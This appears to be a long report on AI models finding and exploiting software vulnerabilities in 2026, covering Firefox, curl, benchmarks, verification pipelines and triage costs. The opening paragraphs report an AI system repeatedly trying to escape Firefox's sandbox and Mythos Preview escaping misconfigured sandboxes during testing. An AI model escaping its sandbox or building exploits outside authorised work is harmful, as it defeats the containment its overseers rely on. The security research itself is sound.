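Firefox's own defences have also stopped models. After researchers repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox through one kind of weakness, Mozilla redesigned the affected part of the browser instead of fixing each case. When its engineers later read their AI system's logs, they saw many attempts to escape the same way, and the redesign had blocked them all.

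Outside testers had a similar result with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. It could escape sandboxes that had known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, but it found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so it might have found one with a higher limit.

### How Mozilla rates a bug without an exploit

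Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it produces certain kinds of memory error and ordinary browsing could trigger it. Its engineers generally don't build an exploit to check whether the bug is dangerous. They assume that someone could exploit it with enough effort, which saves time and lowers the risk of dismissing a bug that an attacker could use.

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Under its own rules, Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, but nobody has shown that an attacker could use every one of the 180. curl's policy requires more evidence of harm, which is probably one reason so few AI findings in curl count as vulnerabilities. The difference between the two projects also partly reflects real risk, because a browser constantly runs code from strangers and a memory error in it is more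 likely to matter.

Some of the bugs Mozilla published involve escaping the sandbox. For these, the model was allowed to assume that an attacker had already taken over the restricted process, and to alter Firefox's code inside that process to simulate the takeover. Mozilla's reward programme for outside researchers has similar rules. A working demonstration of such an escape covers only the second part of an attack.

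Mozilla doesn't report how many suspected bugs its system raised and discarded, so a false discovery rate can't be calculated from the 271. Its engineers say earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false positives to be practical on a large scale.

Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and another 111 came from Mozilla's other internal work. About a third of those 111 were further Mythos findings, another third came from the same system running other models, and the rest from fuzzing and other methods.

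Mozilla's engineers credit the jump to both the new model and better techniques for directing the models and filtering their output. During the same months, they had moved from watching single searches in a terminal to running many at once on separate machines. Even Opus 4.6, the model they started with, had found what they considered an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities.

### Better exploits, and more money for searching

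The research group Epoch AI examined this problem across the industry in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview and draws separate conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

To compare models on exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

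Epoch AI gives two reasons why some earlier comparisons found no difference between the two models. Some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, and the gap appeared only on harder ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Much of the improvement on the index came from benchmarks that require a working attack, though the index also includes CyberGym, which requires only a crash, and a test of turning plain instructions into computer commands.

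The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret because a better model and extra spending arrived at the same time. Epoch AI counted high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic also began Project Glasswing in April, offering selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models to search important software.

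The number of flaws people find depends on how much they search as well as how good their tools are. With the same budget for an older model, organisations might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear. Measuring it would require giving two models the same code and budget and having experts judge every report.

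Mozilla grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271 from Mythos, under three CVE numbers. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), two Mozilla staff members, explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally. The number of advisories would therefore rise even if Mozilla found no more bugs than before. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to assign numbers to flaws they find themselves.

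One of Anthropic's internal tests partly avoids the problem of spending. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points (places where a fuzzer can feed input into a program) in open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview therefore caused more than twice as many with the same number of runs, although it may have used more computing power in each.

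The difference was larger at the higher levels. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went further, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets. The test supports Epoch AI's view that exploitation improved more than discovery, but also suggests that discovery improved. However, the test measured crashes, some of which were probably not vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI also infers from Mythos's low yield on curl that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos could have found. That may be true, but curl's later releases showed that Mythos and the earlier tools had all missed many other flaws.

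Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in discovery was probably fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. Carlini and colleagues have some evidence for the second point. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic hired the contractors, who did not maintain the software themselves. curl's maintainers accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities that the Mythos scan had listed as confirmed.

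### Exploiting a supplied flaw and finding one unaided

Most published success rates are for flaws that the testers gave the model. This is realistic for some attacks, because every security patch points to the flaw it fixes, and people who haven't installed the patch remain exposed. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, can use a Firefox patch to work out an attack on older versions.

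The largest published count of exploits is also for known flaws. In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and developed 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user more privileges. If each exploit used a different one of those vulnerabilities, the success rate was 55%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model also found 81 new flaws in Firefox, but the 948 exploits are all for Linux.

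The tests differ in how much of the search they leave to the model.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must find for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | A set of crashes | Which crash it can exploit, and how |
| ExploitBench | The patch for one flaw | How to trigger and exploit the flaw |
| ExploitGym | A description and a triggering input | How to exploit the flaw |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test | An entry point into a program | A flaw and a way to gain control through it |
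| SCONE-bench | A financial program that attackers have robbed | The flaw and a way to take the money |

The newer version of Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to measuring both abilities at once on ordinary software. It covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects and gives the model no clues about any particular flaw.

| Model | Caused at least a crash | Reached the top level |
|---|---|---|
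| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% of trials | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% of trials | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% of trials | 17 |

The three models were equally good at causing a crash, but Mythos 5.1 reached the top level, taking control of what the program does next, about four times as often as Opus 5. This control is an important part of an exploit but not a complete attack. Mythos 5.1 achieved it only about 2% of the time, assuming each entry point got one trial.

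The figures near 80% would be far lower on arbitrary code. Anthropic selected entry points with a known crashing input, so nearly all had something to find. In the earlier test on 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview crashed fewer than one in ten.

In SCONE-bench, a model must complete a simulated theft from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. For an updated version, Anthropic used 12 real thefts that became public after the training data of all the tested models ended. Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in every case within eight attempts, taking a simulated $35 million in total. Here too, every program was known to contain an exploitable flaw, and smart contracts are usually far smaller than a browser.

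The evidence for unaided attacks on large production systems consists mainly of individual successes. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major browser when a user asked it to. One of its browser exploits combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

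When Carlini and colleagues published these results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so most of the details were secret. The researchers published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their files, which will let others confirm later that the files existed in April but can't show in advance that an exploit works.

In the same work, Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines separate from the computer running them, but could not build a working exploit for it. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious lets an outsider crash a machine but not control it. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

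The older claim that language models rarely produce working exploits is out of date for the strongest models when they are given a suitable flaw. Carlini and colleagues' successful browser attacks show that a model can also succeed when it starts with nothing but a fully defended browser. However, they don't report how many attempts those attacks took or how many targets the model failed on, so there is no success rate to compare with the 98% on the Firefox test.

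## Checking findings before they are reported

A working exploit settles most doubts about a finding, but few findings get one. Someone has to sort the rest into real flaws and mistakes, either before the report goes out or after a maintainer receives it. In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published results from a pilot in which they did this sorting themselves. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

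### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

According to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code of six projects (AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty), and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate findings. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked the remaining findings by hand, confirmed that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

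The pilot took its code name from MDASH, a Microsoft system. Microsoft says that one group of MDASH's agents proposes findings and a second group argues for and against each one. The system then merges equivalent findings and, where the type of flaw allows it, builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw.

"Thousands" presumably means at least 2,000, so at least 95% of the raw findings never reached a maintainer as separate reports. This percentage is not a false discovery rate, because removing duplicates discards true findings along with false ones, and researchers with limited time may have set aside real but minor bugs. 商傳媒 doesn't say how many findings each stage removed, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from the models and how much from the seven researchers.

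By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in a release. If a fix means the maintainers accepted the report, they accepted at least 56%. The other 44 reports could be waiting for attention or could be wrong. A fix also doesn't show that the maintainers considered the problem a vulnerability, since curl's developers fix many bugs they refuse to call vulnerabilities.

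The researchers spent about two days per project on the manual check. That is about an hour of work for each of the 99 reports if one researcher checked each project, or almost seven hours if all seven checked every project. Both estimates include time spent on findings they rejected.

An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects' maintainers at least 1,000 hours, compared with 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that the hard part was fixing them in the little time maintainers have.

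### Models that check other models' findings

A cheaper approach is to have a second model read the first one's findings. How much this helps depends on how many real findings the filter keeps and how many false ones it lets through. If it keeps a share *k* of the real findings and a share *m* of the false ones, then

$$\frac{\text{real findings left}}{\text{false findings left}} = \frac{\text{real findings before}}{\text{false findings before}} \times \frac{k}{m}$$

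The detector in the earlier example produced 8 real findings and 200 false ones in a project of 10,000 functions. The table below shows how different filters would change that list.

| Filter | Real kept | False kept | Real left | False left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Lenient | 96% | 75% | 7.7 | 150 | 5% |
| Strict | 90% | 6.7% | 7.2 | 13.4 | 35% |
| Two strict filters with independent errors | 81% | 0.45% | 6.5 | 0.9 | 88% |

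The lenient filter is close to what Jain and colleagues found for models acting as judges, which accepted 96% of correct answers but rejected fewer than 25% of wrong ones (cited in Agarwal 2026, *Refute-or-Promote*). The strict filter removes the same share of false findings as the best agent in Xiong and Zhang's test on CodeQL warnings, which recognised 93.3% of the false alarms. The 90% for real findings is an assumption.

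The last row is far better than the others, but it requires two reviewers who make unrelated mistakes. Agarwal cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which language models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and more capable models agreed more often. Suppose half of the 13.4 false findings that pass the strict filter would convince any reviewer of the same kind. About 7 false findings would then remain however many such reviewers read the list, alongside at most 7 real ones, and precision would stay close to 50%.

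Agarwal found an extreme case of this in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An early campaign used more than 80 agents, which reported a padding oracle, a difference in how a program responds to altered messages that can help an attacker decrypt them. All ten agents assigned to review the finding confirmed it, including one acting as a senior arbiter. (Elsewhere Agarwal writes that all of the 80 or more agents endorsed it.) A separate instance that had not seen the discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. OpenSSL returned identical values in the two cases with a wrong key, so the difference the attack needed did not exist.

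The reviewers had all assumed that a message with valid padding must contain the real key. That is true of the original message, but if an attacker alters a message and the padding happens to be valid, OpenSSL extracts a wrong key, which fails a later check in the same way as invalid padding. Counting votes could not have revealed the mistake, because ten reviewers who share an assumption provide little more evidence than one.

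After this failure, Agarwal required practical tests and eventually settled on four stages. In the first, one agent argues that the finding is a vulnerability, while two others try to refute it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The second stage adds more agents and gives them different amounts of background. In the third, agents run a test and reconsider the severity rating. In the fourth, a model from another developer reviews the remaining findings.

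Over 31 days and seven targets, this process rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal reports that the first stage rejected 63% of candidates and the second rejected 42% of the rest. Those two stages would account for about 134 of the 135 rejections, yet Agarwal credits a later stage, the outside model, with about five. The figures are estimates Agarwal made afterwards by fitting several differently organised campaigns into one scheme, so they are only a rough guide to how many candidates each stage rejects. In the two campaigns that used the settled procedure, agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

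A high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right. In lcms2, a colour-management library, the agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw because they believed triggering it required a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to look for a way around that objection, found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough, and the flaw received a CVE number. Agarwal had to intervene to get the flaw reconsidered. Nobody measured how many other real flaws the process discarded.

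In libfuse, a library for building file systems, the outside model found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that models from the first developer had approved, and 3 bugs those models had missed. The whole effort produced four CVEs and eight merged security fixes without a CVE. But Agarwal worked alone, learned as the work went on and didn't test the stages separately, so the results can't show how much each kind of review contributed.

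Static-analyser warnings are easier to filter than a language model's findings. An analyser's mistakes come from fixed rules, such as treating a harmless function as dangerous, and a model that reads the code can often recognise them. When a language model makes the same mistake by misreading the code, a second model may misread it too. A separate test is therefore needed to show whether Xiong and Zhang's good results also hold for an agent's own findings.

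### Checks that run the program

Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of finding in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*. They ran a system built on Claude Opus 5.5 on 11 popular Python web applications with about 1.16 million lines of code. The model first wrote a rule for what each of 5,406 functions should do. A conventional tool called CrossHair then treated each function's inputs as unknowns in a set of equations and tried to solve for values that would make the function break its rule. While writing the rules, the model also noted functions that looked wrong.

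Another agent audited every suspicion from either source.

| Source of the suspicion | Functions audited | Judged to contain a real bug |
|---|---|---|
| CrossHair | 1,609 | 226 (14%) |
| The model, while writing the rules | 1,013 | 991 (98%) |

Most of CrossHair's false alarms came from the simplified database the system built for it, which could return records that a real database never would. The auditor rejected many of these but accepted nearly all the suspicions the model had formed by reading the code. The auditor may have been too lenient toward suspicions like its own, or the suspicions may have been good.

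Attempts to reproduce the bugs favour the second explanation, at least in part. The two sources overlapped, leaving 1,064 distinct functions. For each, an agent wrote a test that ran the real code, and 1,050 of the tests (99%) reproduced the bug. Granberry and colleagues also had the same model simply inspect the code for bugs, and had a sceptical verifier screen the results. They tested its findings in 1,126 functions and reproduced 1,086 (96%). So after screening, a strong model of late 2026 was nearly always right about the program behaviour it described.

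It is less certain that the reproduced behaviours were bugs. One of the researchers examined 100 of them, 50 from each method, without knowing which method had found them, and judged 71 to be real bugs. The rejected ones were mostly intended behaviour or cases that couldn't arise in practice, often because the user interface blocks an input that the underlying program accepts.

A stricter test removed many of these. For most bugs, an agent also triggered the failure through a public entry point of the running application, as a user would. The reviewer judged 82% of those real, compared with 4 of the 18 that an agent had reproduced only by calling a function directly. Requiring the stricter test would have discarded 14 false findings and 4 real ones in this sample. The reviewer knew both systems well but didn't maintain any of the applications. Maintainers had already fixed 22 of 45 high-ranked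 bugs that the researchers looked up in the current code, which provides some independent support.

Few of the 1,050 bugs the study counted were serious. The auditor rated 689 as low severity, 39 as high and one as critical.

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to vulnerabilities, with a stricter standard. Its system collects many candidates using automatically written search rules, and an agent then tries to produce two kinds of proof for each. A proof of vulnerability makes the program break a security rule in a test set-up, usually with a crash. A proof of exploitability must attack a realistic installation and gain something, such as the contents of a protected file. A small trusted program checks the second kind by hiding a random secret that the agent can obtain only if the attack works, so a persuasive but false account gets no credit.

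Each step sharply reduced the number of results from 50 widely used projects with 136 million lines of code. The table gives the totals and the figures for a few of the projects.

| Project | Candidates | Proofs of vulnerability | Proofs of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| MariaDB | 1,069 | 100 | 63 |
| QEMU | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| vLLM | 251 | 56 | 49 |
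| Tomcat | 98 | 34 | 32 |
| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

The choice of check can change which project looks more vulnerable. FreeBSD had more crashes in a test set-up than MariaDB (180 against 100), but only 3 of them became working attacks, compared with 63 in MariaDB.

The 17,064 candidates without a proof of exploitability are not all false. As Shakevsky and colleagues point out, a failed proof shows only that one attempt did not work. An attack may require several flaws together, or the agent may refuse to write it. The system also can't check some types of flaw, including cross-site scripting, one of the most common types in Semgrep's 2025 audit. Checking by execution removes false alarms but also discards some real flaws, and nobody has measured how many were discarded in this case.

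Shakevsky and colleagues also ran Codex and Claude Code without Antiproof on 66 known vulnerabilities. They told the agents to find every vulnerability in a candidate file and supply a proof of concept, and allowed 30 minutes per target. The plain agents found 56% to 59% of the vulnerabilities, and Antiproof found 89% to 97%, depending on the model. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how many false alarms the plain agents raised.

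### What a reproducer settles

In 2025, curl received reports about functions that did not exist, so the most important doubt about a report was whether the function it described was real. A working reproducer, or proof of concept, shows that the function exists and does what the report describes.

This holds only if the reproducer tests the right thing. One of Agarwal's agents wrote a proof of concept that seemed to detect secret data leaking from the encryption library wolfSSL, but it was detecting a value that the proof itself had computed. Tests for wrong output have a similar weakness, because the agent decides which output would have been right. Running such a test confirms what the program produced, but not whether the agent was right to expect something else.

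Even a sound reproducer can't show that the behaviour breaks a security promise. Granberry and colleagues found that a user of the chat application Zulip could cause a server error by choosing a very long password. Anyone can repeat this through the public interface, and a developer would probably want to fix it. But an attacker seems to gain little from causing an error in their own request. OSS-Scanner sent curl 45 findings, each with a reproducer, and the curl team accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

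A proof of exploitability demonstrates a gain for the attacker, but it depends on assumptions about who the attacker is and how people install the program. The same behaviour can be a serious vulnerability in a program meant for the open internet and expected in one meant for a private network. Many projects don't state these assumptions, so Antiproof has language models infer them from the documentation. Shakevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the system may report attacks the developers never promised to prevent.

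Maintainers aren't always right when they reject a finding. Shakevsky and colleagues cite a dispute over Ray, a system for running AI workloads on many machines, in which maintainers saw no vulnerability while attackers were exploiting the behaviour. A maintainer's refusal shows that a finding lies outside what the project promises, but people who use the software in some other way may still be at risk.

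The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes an attempt to settle these questions before scanning. Its security team worked with projects on threat models, documents that set out which attackers a program is supposed to withstand. The foundation then scanned 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August. The approach is sensible because so many accurate findings fail at curl for this reason, though the foundation presents the work as unfinished.

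### The figures from Anthropic's reviewers

The best published evidence against a continuing false-alarm problem is Anthropic's public tally of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms, which reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real and write the report. By November 2, the firms had judged 6,009 of 6,376 findings valid. That is a false discovery rate of 5.8%, compared with 86% for Claude Code in Semgrep's 2025 audit.

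The firms judged the findings before most of the maintainers had seen anything. They count a finding as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. The 94.2% therefore agrees quite well with the comparable figure from curl, where 91% of OSS-Scanner's findings described a real defect. It is not comparable with the 11% that the curl team accepted as vulnerabilities.

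The firms had also reviewed only 17% of the models' 37,966 candidates, and these were probably a favourable sample. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, so the 94.2% cannot be assumed to hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic engaged the firms itself and warns that some of their judgements may be wrong. It considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

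| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by the firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without this review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

An acknowledgement means only that the maintainers responded. They had fixed 12% of the 5,087 reported findings, but the share they accepted could be much higher, since many reports were recent. The direct reports, 63% of the total, may contain more false positives than the rest.

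Anthropic's figures and those from the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, in which at least 95% of the raw findings were dropped, can both be right because they start counting at different points. The pilot's figure covers the whole path from a model's first output to a finished report, including the removal of duplicates, while Anthropic's starts with candidates it has chosen to send to a paid reviewer. For similar work, a lab or vendor can report a precision of 5% or 94% depending on where it chooses to start counting. The models and projects also differed.

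Other organisations with access to Mythos have also praised it. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* lists the British government, Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Oracle among those that reviewed it favourably soon after its launch in April. The Apache foundation's security team analysed early Mythos-based scans of two of its projects and found the results "specific, well-reasoned, and detailed enough to provide value". These accounts come from people who read the findings and had to act on them. But the reviewers received special access, a donation from Anthropic made the foundation's scans possible, and a false-positive rate can't be calculated from praise without counts. Stenberg, who published his counts, found hardly any false positives among Mythos's ordinary bugs but three among its five claimed vulnerabilities.

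Large totals can also be misleading. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases, with 466 fixes merged and another 213 proposed. The total includes reports that people closed during triage, and the remaining 1,357 appear under the single label "reported + confirmed". The merged fixes show that maintainers found at least 23% of the total worth acting on.

### Who pays for triage

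Checking findings by running code is cheap. Granberry and colleagues spent about $925 testing the plain inspection's findings in 1,126 functions, or about 82 cents per function. Antiproof's scan of 50 projects cost $2,828, or about $5.50 per proof of exploitability. Agarwal paid about $250 for a month's use of the models, not counting labour.

Human review is much more expensive. One vendor estimates that a scan costs $315 and that reviewing its 3,560 findings costs $128,000, about 400 times as much. That is $36 per finding. Li, Jiang and colleagues took about 23 minutes per warning, and at that speed $36 per finding works out to about $94 an hour, a plausible wage for a security engineer. Testing the same findings at 82 cents each would cost about $2,900. The saving would depend on how many findings passed, because a person would still have to decide whether each of those mattered.

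Even well-funded teams run short of reviewers. Shakevsky and colleagues had 510 proofs of exploitability but, for lack of time, selected only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, which had led to 12 CVEs when they wrote. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it discloses findings. By November, fewer than a third of the findings its firms had confirmed had reached a maintainer. More than 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by the firms nor reported directly by Anthropic, if those two groups don't overlap. One person working full time would need more than five years to read them at 23 minutes each, and the firms also have to reproduce each flaw and write a report.

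When nobody checks findings before they are reported, maintainers have to. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide by the Linux Foundation's open-source security project Alpha-Omega, notes that the people who triage reports and write fixes are mostly unpaid volunteers. It cites a count of 88,601 new CVEs by October 29, 2026, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern.

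Some projects now choose to receive unchecked findings. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes an optional fast track for reports that no human has reviewed, meant for projects that can already keep up with verified serious ones. Maintainers who enrol get findings sooner but take over the triage that Anthropic would otherwise pay for. This is fair to a team that has the time and can leave when it doesn't. The Apache foundation chose to run scans centrally partly because outsiders were going to send its projects AI-generated reports anyway, and maintainers might not have had time to review even the useful ones.

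### Bounty programmes in 2026

Bounties make the division of work more uneven, because the person who sends a report doesn't have to check it. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and a valid one earns $500 (both invented figures). The reporter then breaks even if one report in 500 is right. If each report takes half an hour to read, the organisation that receives them spends 250 hours for every real vulnerability, even if it pays only for valid reports.

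Several other bug bounty programmes changed in the months after curl ended its own. In March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded flaws in widely used open-source software. According to Agarwal, HackerOne said that AI had increased submissions beyond what its reviewers could handle. In July, GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

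Removing the reward discourages people who send reports for money, but it doesn't make a correct report any quicker to review. The curl project received more reports after it stopped paying for them than before.
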